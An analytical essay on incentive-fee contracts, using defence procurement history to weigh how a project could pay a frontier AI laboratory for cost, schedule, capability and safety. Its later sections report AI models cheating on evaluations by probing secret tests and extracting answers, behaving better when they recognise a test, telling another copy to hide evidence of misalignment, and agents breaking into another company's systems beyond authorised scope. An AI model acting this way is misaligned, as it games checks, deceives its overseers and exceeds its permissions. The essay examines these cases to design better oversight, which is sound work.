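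The incentives in early contracts may also have been too weak to show an effect. In the Logistics Management Institute's *An Examination of the Foundations of Incentive Contracting* (1968), a report for the Defense Department, the usual shares run from 98/2 to 70/30. At 98/2, the contractor bears two cents of each overrun dollar and has little reason to change how it works. The report recommends larger contractor shares, arguing that a contractor with more of its own money at stake will take at least somewhat more care over costs. That is reasonable, but a project that moved from 80/20 to 50/50 could not be sure of a lower cost.

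### Better control or an easier target

A small overrun may mean only that the target cost was generous. Suppose the laboratory in the running example spends 1,010 under the 80/20 formula. With a target cost of 1,000 and a target fee of 80, it overruns by 1 per cent and earns a fee of 78, so the project pays 1,088 in total. With a target cost of 1,060 and the same target fee, it underruns by nearly 5 per cent and earns 90, so the project pays 1,100. The second contract would look better in a study of overruns, even though it cost the project 12 more.

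Arnold and colleagues call this the risk-offset effect, because the contractor offsets the risk of an incentive contract by asking for a higher target. Cross and Fisher suspected this effect in their own data, and it could account for all of the saving they calculated.

Arnold and colleagues add that sorting projects by risk could also explain why incentive contracts overrun less. Officials are supposed to use these contracts when they can estimate the cost well, and such projects would overrun less under any contract. Suppose predictable projects overrun by 2 per cent on average and novel ones by 10 per cent, whatever the contract. If 80 per cent of the incentive contracts and 20 per cent of the fixed-fee contracts are for predictable projects, the average overruns will be 3.6 and 8.4 per cent. The incentive contracts will appear to save 4.8 points, close to what Fisher found, even though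 the incentive had no effect. In practice, officials clearly did sort projects. In Belden's sample, 74 per cent of the fixed-price-incentive contracts were for production and 70 per cent of the fixed-fee ones were for research and development.

Real incentive effects, padded targets and sorting could all have contributed, and we can't tell from these studies how much each did. Arnold and colleagues think it would take deliberate experiments to find out whether incentives lower costs. For example, a buyer could randomly assign contract types to similar jobs and compare final costs instead of overruns.

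Their main conclusion is that contracts with incentive fees generally have less cost growth, but that wider use of them would not necessarily give the department better results. If officials use an incentive contract for a project whose cost nobody can predict, the contractor will probably demand a very high target cost. If it accepts a low one, it will probably overrun and then seek more money, possibly in court. Contractors also charge for the extra risk. In about 6,900 Army and Air Force contracts, negotiated profit was 1.1 percentage points higher on cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts than on fixed-fee ones, and 2.4 points higher on fixed-price-incentive contracts. Even if the buyer saves nothing, it may gain from a more predictable budget.

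### Later evidence

Arnold and colleagues' new data support the first half of their conclusion less well than they suggest. In 294 contracts with records of budgeted and actual cost, they found no significant relationship between contract type and cost growth. They point out that 77 per cent of fixed-fee contracts had their budgets reset, against 69 per cent of cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts, a difference that may hide a benefit of incentives. But the resets had erased the earlier cost history, so the researchers could not measure any such benefit.

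In a separate set of completed contracts, final cost averaged 1.16 times the initial figure for 26 fixed-price-incentive contracts and 1.89 times for 29 cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts. A few enormous overruns raised the cost-plus-incentive-fee average, and most of those contracts finished much closer to target. Eight fixed-fee contracts averaged only 1.04 times. Eight is too few for a firm comparison, but these contracts provide no evidence that incentives reduced cost growth.

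The GAO's 2005 criticism of excessive fees covered incentive fees as well as award fees. As Hildebrandt points out, much of the discussion judged contractors' fees by the performance of the whole programme, although the buyer causes much of a programme's cost growth. A contractor can meet its own targets on a programme that goes badly, so a high incentive fee there does not show that the formula failed. The fee would suggest failure if the buyer had raised the targets to cover the contractor's own overruns.

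The department later favoured incentive contracts again under Better Buying Power, a set of purchasing reforms, and based this preference on price data from 2014. *Contract Type*, a policy page from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), claims that earlier studies had "debunked" this preference. The NDIA represents defence companies and wants officials to be free to choose the contract type. The 2009 study gives a reason to doubt such comparisons, but it could not have tested data published five years later.

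NDIA also cites a 2013 IDA report on mature products in stable production. According to that report, firm-fixed-price contracts gave contractors more reason to invest in cutting costs than fixed-price-incentive contracts did, and led to lower prices. The theory of cost sharing would predict this.

### What contractors respond to

The fee may have had little effect because contractors cared more about other goals. The Logistics Management Institute compared six studies it considered among the most thorough, including Frederic Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1964) and Jones's work. The studies broadly agreed that contractors rarely tried to earn as much as possible on a single contract. A company might accept a low profit, or even a loss, to develop skills for future work, keep scarce engineers, spread its fixed costs or keep a competitor out of the market. Executives also had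 a personal reason to do this, because their pay followed sales much more closely than profit.

Contractors could even have reasons to avoid a large profit. It might make officials suspect that the contractor padded its cost estimate, make the next negotiation harder, or lead the government to reclaim part of the money. A very large reward for savings might therefore influence contractors less than its size would suggest.

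The six studies also found that contractors would not give up technical performance for profit, because their reputation and future sales depended on it. Belden's data are consistent with this. Performance incentives changed the fee on 34 contracts and raised it on 26 of them. Of those 26, ten overran their target cost, nine underran it and seven met it, so success on performance was largely unrelated to cost. However, easy performance targets would produce the same pattern.

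Belden found only twelve contracts where a schedule incentive had changed the fee. In eight, it reduced the fee for lateness, and seven of those also overran on cost. That looks more like projects in general trouble than contractors choosing to save money by delivering late, although twelve contracts are too few to be sure.

The largest reward in defence work usually comes from production. Arnold and colleagues describe how firms compete to develop a system, which the winner then produces for ten or fifteen years, usually without a rival. They cite William Rogerson's estimate that defence firms' returns exceeded their cost of capital by 3 to 5 per cent. Most of that profit came from production. Rogerson based his estimate on how companies' share prices moved when they won military aviation contracts.

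A development fee is small compared with what a laboratory can earn from later work. If the later work would earn it 300, overrunning the 80/20 contract by 50 reduces its fee by 10. It gains overall if the extra spending raises its chance of winning the later work by more than 3.3 percentage points. It would have the same reason to overrun to impress its commercial customers.

Larger development incentives would not necessarily solve this. A contractor that lowers the future production price gives up later profit, so the incentive payment would have to exceed the profit it expects to lose. If the buyer removed most of the production profit, firms would have less reason to compete to develop the best system. Arnold and colleagues therefore see a conflict between strong formula incentives and the production profits that attract firms to compete.

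Contractors can still respond to profit rules. Three times between 1976 and 1986, the department raised the profit it allowed on equipment used for its contracts, and each time defence firms increased their equipment relative to labour. Other causes may have contributed. A company could plan more easily around a rule that applied to its defence contracts generally than around the fee on one of them.

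### Formulas as a statement of priorities

Defenders of formulas reply that a formula shows the contractor what the buyer wants, even if the money itself has little effect. The six studies that the Logistics Management Institute compared support this. When officials had to negotiate an incentive, they analysed their requirements more thoroughly and described the work more precisely. Contractors' managers paid special attention to the goals and could see their relative importance.

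The institute points out that none of this requires the fee to vary. A buyer could work out the same values and put them in the contract as guidance. To test the idea, the institute and the Air Force took more than twenty existing contracts and, with help from officials who had written them, drew curves showing which outcomes the government valued equally. In every case, the officials found something in the contract that misrepresented what the government wanted.

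According to the six studies, contractors ignored an incentive when they found it conflicted with the government's interest. That limited the damage from bad formulas, but it also suggests the money had little influence. An AI laboratory might be less inclined to ignore a badly designed bonus that also served its commercial interests.

### Development work with few bidders

Most of the favourable evidence comes from fixed-price-incentive contracts, which buyers used mainly for production. In Belden's sample, the average overruns, as percentages, were quite different for research and development:

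| Contract type | Production | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price-incentive | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | −2.7 | 5.6 |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 1.3 | 2.4 |

In research and development, both kinds of incentive contract had larger overruns than fixed-fee contracts. The difference did not meet the strict significance test Belden used, and incentive contracts may have gone to harder projects in those years. Still, anyone who expects an 80/20 formula to prevent overruns on a frontier AI project is relying on results from production contracts.

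Development costs can also miss their target by more than a fee formula covers. Belden cites Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer's finding that cost predictions for twelve weapon systems were wrong by an average of 220 per cent of the initial target. An overrun of that size would bring the cost in the running example to 3,200, but the fee stops changing at 1,300. Some of the studies that the Logistics Management Institute used concluded that incentives did not suit research and early development, where they were little more than a gamble. Much frontier AI work is probably closer to that stage than to engineering a known design.

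Padding is also more likely when only a few laboratories can bid, so a low overrun on a frontier AI contract would be particularly weak evidence of good cost control. Comparing the laboratory's final cost with an independent estimate made before the negotiation could provide better evidence.

The institute recommended that the department keep cost incentives in development contracts but drop performance incentives. It argued that contractors already wanted high performance and had made most of the decisions that affected it before they signed. The department responded that it planned no basic change in policy, and its later guidance on first development contracts tends to favor performance incentives.

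The institute's point about timing may apply less to AI. An aircraft builder commits early to one design, but a laboratory can change its training methods or train further late in a project, so a bonus could still affect its decisions. The institute's point about motivation probably applies more to AI, because a capability bonus may pay for improvements the laboratory would have made anyway for its own customers.

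The evidence that contractors look beyond the fee probably also applies to frontier laboratories. But a defence buyer controls the production contract its contractors hope to win, while much of a laboratory's reward would come from private customers and investors, and the project could attach no conditions to that money. The project could make follow-on contracts depend on the laboratory's conduct on the first, but this would influence the laboratory only if those contracts were valuable enough to compete with its commercial business.

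## Choosing measures that a frontier AI contract could pay on

In the running example, the laboratory earns 2 for each capability point, which is one point on a test the parties still have to choose. A measure is fit to pay on if it rises when the project gets more of what it wants, the laboratory can't easily raise it in any other way, and it means the same at the end of the contract as at the beginning. Speed over a measured course met all three conditions for the Wright brothers' aircraft, but most measures of an AI system fail at least one.

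### Cost, when computing prices move

Cost is the easiest measure to define, because the project can check staff hours against timesheets and energy against meters. Computing is harder to price because a laboratory may own its chips, or rent them from an investor on terms nobody else gets.

Prices can also change faster than the contract does. Suppose half of the target cost of 1,000 is computing. If computing is 30 per cent cheaper than the parties assumed, the laboratory spends 850 without having improved anything, and its fee rises from 80 to 110. If computing is 30 per cent more expensive, the fee falls to 50. The project can remove most of this effect by tying the target cost to a published rental price for a named chip, so that the laboratory gains only by using fewer chip-hours.

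The number of chip-hours can change suddenly too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two settings in the software around its model GPT-5.6 Sol, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. On a set of puzzle games, the model then produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). If the parties to a contract had agreed a target for running costs a week earlier, it would have been far too high. OpenAI already used both settings in its commercial products, so a fee for the saving would have rewarded very little effort.

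Successive targets are a partial remedy. The parties set them provisionally at signing and make them firm later. The codified US rule, *16.403-2 Fixed-price incentive (successive targets) contracts*, also requires them to agree at signing on a formula for the firm profit, with upper and lower limits. They later negotiate the firm target cost using the costs so far, and the formula gives the firm profit. They can then settle on a fixed price or keep sharing costs until the work ends.

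In the fixed-price-incentive example, the target cost is 1,000, the target profit is 100 and the share is 50/50. Suppose the initial formula adds 10 cents of profit for each dollar by which the firm target cost falls below 1,000. After the first large training run, the parties set the firm target cost at 850, which makes the firm target profit 115. A laboratory that then spends 850 earns 115, instead of the 175 it would have earned under the original targets.

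The laboratory now has a reason to hide savings until the reset. If it persuades the project to set the firm target at 900, its target profit is 110, and it earns another 25 by spending 850. Hiding 50 of savings gains it 20 compared with a firm target of 850. The rule allows this contract type only if the contractor's accounting system can supply adequate data for the negotiation. For an AI laboratory, that data should include its records of computing use. The parties can also use costs from other contracts for similar work. They should agree in advance that the ceiling price will fall too, because 1,200 would be 141 per cent of a firm target of 850.

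### Delivery dates

A delivery date is easy to check, but the contract has to define what counts as delivery. Otherwise, a laboratory that earns 5 for each month gained could hand over an unfinished model. The delivery date should therefore be the day the laboratory submits a model that goes on to pass the minimum capability and safety tests.

Counting from the submission date keeps slow testing by the project from reducing the laboratory's fee. If the model fails, the count should resume on the day the project returns it. Delivering a month early is also no longer worth 25 to the project if another company puts an equally good model on sale before delivery.

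### Capability tests that run out

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 31 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The previous record was 19 per cent. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

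A project that signed its contract in January might have counted each percentage point on Tier 4 as one capability point and set an ambitious target of 40 per cent. A model scoring 75 per cent in June would then have earned a bonus of 70, although the fee can rise by only 60 in total. The bonus would have paid for progress that the laboratories were making anyway. If the contract had run into the autumn, Tier 4 would have had almost no room left to measure further progress.

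The project could instead pay for the model's lead over the best model on sale at delivery. In June, Claude Fable 5's lead of 13 points over GPT-5.5 would have been worth 26. The comparison should leave out the contractor's own products, because otherwise the contractor would gain by delaying them. The measure also stops working near the top of the scale, because once rival models score 98 per cent, no contractor can lead by more than two points.

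The test itself may contain errors. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. An earlier correction for two faulty problems, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, changed several models' scores. Two problems out of 48 are 4.2 percentage points, which would be worth 8.3 in the running example. A contract needs a rule for what happens to the fee when someone finds such an error after payment. Errors of this size matter even more where the fee depends on passing a threshold, because a few points can then decide whether the laboratory earns anything.

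### The software around the model

A score depends on the model and on its harness, the software that presents the test, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. The harness can have a large effect, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses the memory features the developer built for the model. The table shows the score and the cost of the run, to the nearest hundred dollars, at four levels of reasoning effort.

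| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores differ by 37.2 points. At 2 a point, the choice of harness would earn the laboratory 74.4 with no change in the model. The two settings described above raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, which would earn 50. Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against a published 30.16, though it is reporting on its own product, a competing harness.

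Even people who follow the field closely can mix these figures up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness.

The right harness depends on what the project is buying. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's tools. A project that will run the model inside the laboratory's software should test it that way. It should use the same harness to set the target and to measure the result, and keep the reasoning effort, number of attempts and computing budget fixed. If the laboratory improves the harness during the work, the project may want to pay for the improvement,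 but at a price it has set specifically for that.

### Secret tests and renewable tests

A fixed public test is the easiest to game, because the contractor can train on the questions or on close copies of them. Keeping the questions secret helps only if the contractor has never had them. Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. A fee should not depend on a test the contractor has partly seen, though such access might be acceptable for research.

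| Kind of test | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and public | Both sides can check every result | The laboratory can train on it |
| Fixed and secret | Harder to train on | Leaks, and still runs out |
| New questions for each round | An old leak is of little use | The difficulty may drift |
| Unsolved problems | No answer exists to leak | Nobody knows what a fair target is |

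The last kind already exists. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and a computer can check the proofs because the problems are written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The answers can't leak before someone finds them. But a target of solving 40 is impossible if half the problems are beyond any current method, and if a rival publishes 20 proofs during the contract, those problems no longer test anything.

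New questions for each round probably suit a contract best, provided the project can keep their difficulty constant. It could check this by giving each new set to similar groups of people and to an old model that it keeps unchanged. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set its human baseline, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. Such testing costs little compared with an $80 million fee, but it would cost far more for questions that only research mathematicians can answer.

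### A bonus for each hour of time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a measure with no maximum score. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from minutes to a day.

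METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

Suppose the target is 10 hours and the project values each hour above it at 1, so that the bonus is 0.2 for each of those hours. A bonus for each doubling might better suit a measure that grows by multiples, so the table also shows a bonus of 5 per doubling.

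| How the cheating attempts count | Time horizon in hours | Bonus at 0.2 an hour | Bonus at 5 a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Left out | 71 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Over 52 | Over 23.8 |

The same model behaviour can earn almost no fee or nearly the maximum, depending on how cheating is counted. Paying by doublings narrows this gap but doesn't close it. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but even then its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which gives a bonus between −1 and 6 at the hourly rate. Excluding the cheating attempts widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks are left with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

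A contract could adopt METR's usual rule and count cheating as failure. The bonus would then depend on how much of the cheating the evaluators notice, and a model that cheated more skilfully would earn its developer more. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so the parties would have to specify both in the contract.

### What each safety measure misses

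Incident counts most resemble the accident figures that buyers collect in other industries, but they depend heavily on how hard the laboratory looks for incidents. Suppose 10 serious incidents happen during the contract and each reported one reduces the fee by 2. A laboratory that finds and reports nine loses 18. A laboratory that spends less on monitoring, and so finds and reports only three, loses 6.

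METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive monitoring had caught cases of GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, and that the company had shared them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A fee that rewarded low counts of detected faults would have penalised OpenAI for the monitoring and openness that reassured METR.

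A penalty for concealment only partly solves the problem. If an unreported incident has a one in ten chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 20 to outweigh a penalty of 2 for reporting it. If reporting carries no penalty, a much smaller one for concealment is enough. The project could also pay for detection. Evaluators could stage 50 incidents in the laboratory's systems and count how many it reports. If it reports 40 of them, along with 8 real ones, there were probably about 10 real incidents. This works only if the laboratory can't tell staged incidents from real ones.

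In a safeguard stress test, skilled testers try to make the model do something forbidden, and the score might be the number of hours they need to succeed. The result covers only the attacks they thought of. New techniques can make a good score worthless within months, even if the contract fixes the number of hours. A laboratory could also pass by making the model refuse almost everything, so the project also needs to test whether the model answers harmless requests.

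This measure can conflict with what the buyer wants. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines some OpenAI models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The dispute at least shows that a refusal rate can appear in a contract as something to reduce.

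Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or automate AI research. Laboratories set thresholds for these abilities in their own safety policies. Paying a laboratory to stay below a threshold would reward it for testing badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 or 38.3 per cent on the same games depending on two settings, and a laboratory could use the better settings for the capability bonus and the worse ones for the danger test. Both tests should therefore use the same harness. A low score also shows only that the model can't do the harm, and doesn't measure the safeguards on a model that can.

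Scope-violation rates measure how often a model goes beyond what its user authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a scope-violation test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it stays within its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

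OpenAI designed the tasks, ran the test and reported the result. Another tester using different tasks might rank the two models in the opposite order. Even if a model commits no violations in n independent runs, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A project would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and a widely used agent might do 3,000 tasks in an hour.

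A safety case is the laboratory's written argument, based on such evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone else accepts or rejects it. Because the argument is specific to the system, it can cover dangers that no standard test includes, and the laboratory can revise it when the model changes. But the laboratory chooses what to include, and a reviewer can easily overlook a danger that was left out. Acceptance is also a judgement by people who may be under pressure to let the project proceed. Acceptance suits a yes-or-no condition much better than a rate per point.

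### Models that recognise a test

Every measure that relies on observing the model's behaviour has a further weakness, because the model may know it is being watched. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

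The trained models also commented more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they believed they were in a test and more if they didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI's own incident reports included cases where the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

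Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, never breaks it when it recognises a test, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate is 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although the model still breaks the rule in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks. A laboratory paid on the measured rate would earn more, perhaps without knowing why the rate had fallen.

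The model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to notice the problem, and tying payment to it could make it less reliable. If the fee fell whenever the reasoning revealed a bad intention, the laboratory would gain by training the model to write reasoning that looks more innocent. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against this reasoning. A contract should require the laboratory to do the same and to report how often the model mentions being tested, but it shouldn't tie payment to what the reasoning contains. Evaluators can also check samples of the model's real work if they have access to the laboratory's internal systems.

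### Who takes the measurements

The laboratory has the best access and the most to gain from a good result. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls self-reporting a conflict of interest. She also says that the risk forecasts laboratories have published contain little evidence. Laboratories' figures are still useful for day-to-day management, as long as someone else produces the figures that affect the fee.

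Outside auditors are more independent, but they depend on what the laboratory shows them. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is among the more open examples. OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that the evaluation is not formal oversight and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A laboratory would have much more reason to block conclusions if a fee were at stake. The contract should let the laboratory remove trade secrets from a published report, but never from the version the project receives.

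Embedded evaluators work inside the laboratory, where they can see training records and internal use of the model as well as the finished product. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The voluntary accord has no legal force, so a project that wanted to rely on it would have to write the same duties into its contract. Embedded evaluators may grow close to the people they work beside, so the project has reason to pay them itself and replace them regularly.

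A government institute doesn't need the laboratory's business and can handle classified material. But if the same government is the buyer, the government may want to get the model quickly or pay a smaller fee. A joint international project could ask an institute from one member country to test a model from another country's laboratory.

State laws set a minimum for incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These duties apply regardless of what the contract pays, so the project can compare a laboratory's reports to the state with its reports to the project.

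### What existing government contracts pay for

No published government contract with a frontier laboratory is known to tie payment to safety results. The closest candidates are the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic describes its own as a two-year agreement for prototypes. HigherGov, a site that tracks US government awards, lists OpenAI's as a fixed-amount agreement worth up to $1,999,999, far below the announced ceiling.

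The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The documents require the laboratories to build prototypes, brief officials, take part in simulated scenarios and hold exercises to forecast the risks of coming models. The Intercept's article describes no payment that depends on how safe the models prove to be. A redacted clause could still contain one, since the government redacted all of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. Officials discussing the original awards mentioned "risk management practices" but not testing. In DefenseScoop, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, called this a missed opportunity.

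When these agreements address safety, they mostly do so by limiting use. The contract language OpenAI has published bars using its model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The model runs only in the cloud, with safeguards OpenAI operates and updates, so the company can check how the department uses it. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to extend its work to classified networks without prohibitions on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then banned Anthropic's services as a supply-chain risk. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with several other companies (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). A federal judge overturned the ban on Anthropic in August.

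These limits mainly restrain the buyer, while a safety term in a fee would restrain the laboratory. The law probably did not prevent the parties from including one, because the July 2025 awards are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR and leave the parties largely free to choose their own payment terms.

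## Why a weighted safety score gets traded away

Suppose the project does what no published contract is known to have done and pays the laboratory partly for safety. Independent evaluators score the model, and the parties agree on a target score. The project decides that a safety point is worth 20 to it. With a contractor's share of 0.2, the usual rule sets the bonus at 4 a point. In millions of dollars, the formula becomes:

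fee = 80 + 0.2 × (1,000 − cost) + 5 × months early + 2 × capability points above target + 4 × safety points above target

Safety points below target reduce the fee at the same rate, and the total fee remains between 20 and 140. One safety point now earns as much as two capability points, or 0.8 of a month on the schedule. A laboratory that gives up one safety point to gain three capability points therefore increases its fee by 2.

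### The skipped test campaign

The laboratory is on course to meet every target, but it still has to run two months of safety tests costing 30. If it skips them, the model will keep faults the tests would have found, and its safety score will be three points lower.

| Effect of skipping | Worth to the project, before fees | Change in the laboratory's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery two months earlier | +50 | +10 |
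| Cost lower by 30 | +30 | +6 |
| Safety three points lower | −60 | −12 |
| Total | +20 | +4 |

The laboratory skips the tests and gains 4 without cheating or hiding anything. The project's stated values make skipping worth 50 + 30 − 60 = 20, and the laboratory receives its usual fifth of that.

The formula has worked as designed. *Structuring multiple-incentive contracts* calls for trade-offs "consistent with the Government's overall objectives for the acquisition", and this trade-off meets that standard if the project's prices describe its objectives. The cost incentive that the American rules require makes matters slightly worse by adding 6 to the reward for leaving out a test.

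If the decision would alarm officials, they have made one of two mistakes. They may have set the value of a safety point too low, perhaps because they counted the project's own losses and left out harm to everyone else. Taxes on harmful activities can have the same problem. As *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a tax set below the full harm to outsiders leaves part of that harm unpriced. Or officials may never have wanted the laboratory to give up these tests, however much time or money that saved, in which case they shouldn't have priced safety this way.

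### Raising the weight

The obvious fix is to give safety a larger weight. Skipping the test campaign earns the laboratory 16 before the safety deduction, so the deduction for the three lost points must be at least 16. The break-even rate is 16 / 3 = 5.33 per point, which implies that a point is worth 26.7 to the project. At 6 per point, the laboratory would lose 18 to gain 16, so it would run the tests.

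This fixes the formula only for this campaign. If another campaign would take four months, cost 60 and also protect three points, skipping it would earn 32, so the break-even rate would be 10.67. To protect every important test, the project would need to know the highest break-even rate among the tests the laboratory might skip, but the laboratory knows far more about those tests than the project does.

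It also has reasons to hurry that the formula leaves out. Suppose that finishing two months early lets it release a commercial version sooner and earn another 50. The break-even rate is then:

(fee gained by skipping + gain outside the contract) / safety points lost = (16 + 50) / 3 = 22 a point

That rate implies a value of 110 a point, more than five times what the project declared. The project cannot directly observe that two months are worth 50 to the laboratory, and that value may change during the contract. If a rival announces a launch date, the two months may be worth 100, while the safety rate stays as the parties set it at signing.

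Some of these outside pressures are specific to the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an "existential race" for market share among frontier developers, which distorts how they divide their research spending. Safety research has large upfront costs, and competitors can benefit from the results, so a laboratory that pays for it keeps only part of the gain. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues for compulsory insurance, but the point about shared benefits doesn't depend on that remedy.

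Commercial interests can favour safety too. If skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and an accident would cost the laboratory 1,000 in lost business, the expected loss is 20. This reduces the outside gain from 50 to 30 and lowers the break-even rate to 15.33. However, Trout points out that a serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A laboratory that considered only its own losses would ignore those of its competitors.

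A rate of 22 is also too high where there is no commercial gain to offset, because the laboratory would be willing to spend up to 110 of mostly public money on a safety point that the project values at 20. Strong rewards also draw effort away from whatever the score measures poorly, so the rating could rise while unmeasured dangers grow.

### A limited penalty for unlimited harm

Increasing the safety weight has no further effect once the fee reaches its minimum. A laboratory that meets every target earns 80, and its fee can't fall below 20, so skipping the tests can reduce its fee by at most 60. In the example, the fee reaches that minimum at a rate of 25.33 per safety point. If skipping the tests brings a commercial gain of 70, no rate will make running them more profitable for the laboratory.

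The problem is worse in a project that is going badly. A laboratory that is four months late and five capability points below target, but on target for cost and safety, earns only 50. It can lose at most another 30, so a commercial gain of 50 outweighs the safety penalty at any rate the project might choose. This laboratory is also probably under the most pressure to hurry.

The project could lower the minimum fee, even below zero, but only as far as the laboratory would accept. The harm from a dangerous model has no such limit.

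When NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, its contract for the shuttle's solid rocket motors limited the penalty for a defective motor. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) sets out the terms. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, kept 60 per cent of any saving below the target cost and earned extra fee if its motors performed successfully. If a defective motor caused the loss of a shuttle or its crew, NASA could reduce the fee by $10 million.

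An account at the Online Ethics Center by a man suing Thiokol over his ruined career compares that penalty with the loss of seven lives and more than $2 billion in hardware. Suppose a better seal would have cut the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight by one percentage point. That would have been worth about $20 million a flight in hardware alone. Thiokol's expected penalty would have fallen by only $100,000, and the company could have earned as much by saving about $170,000 on a pair of motors.

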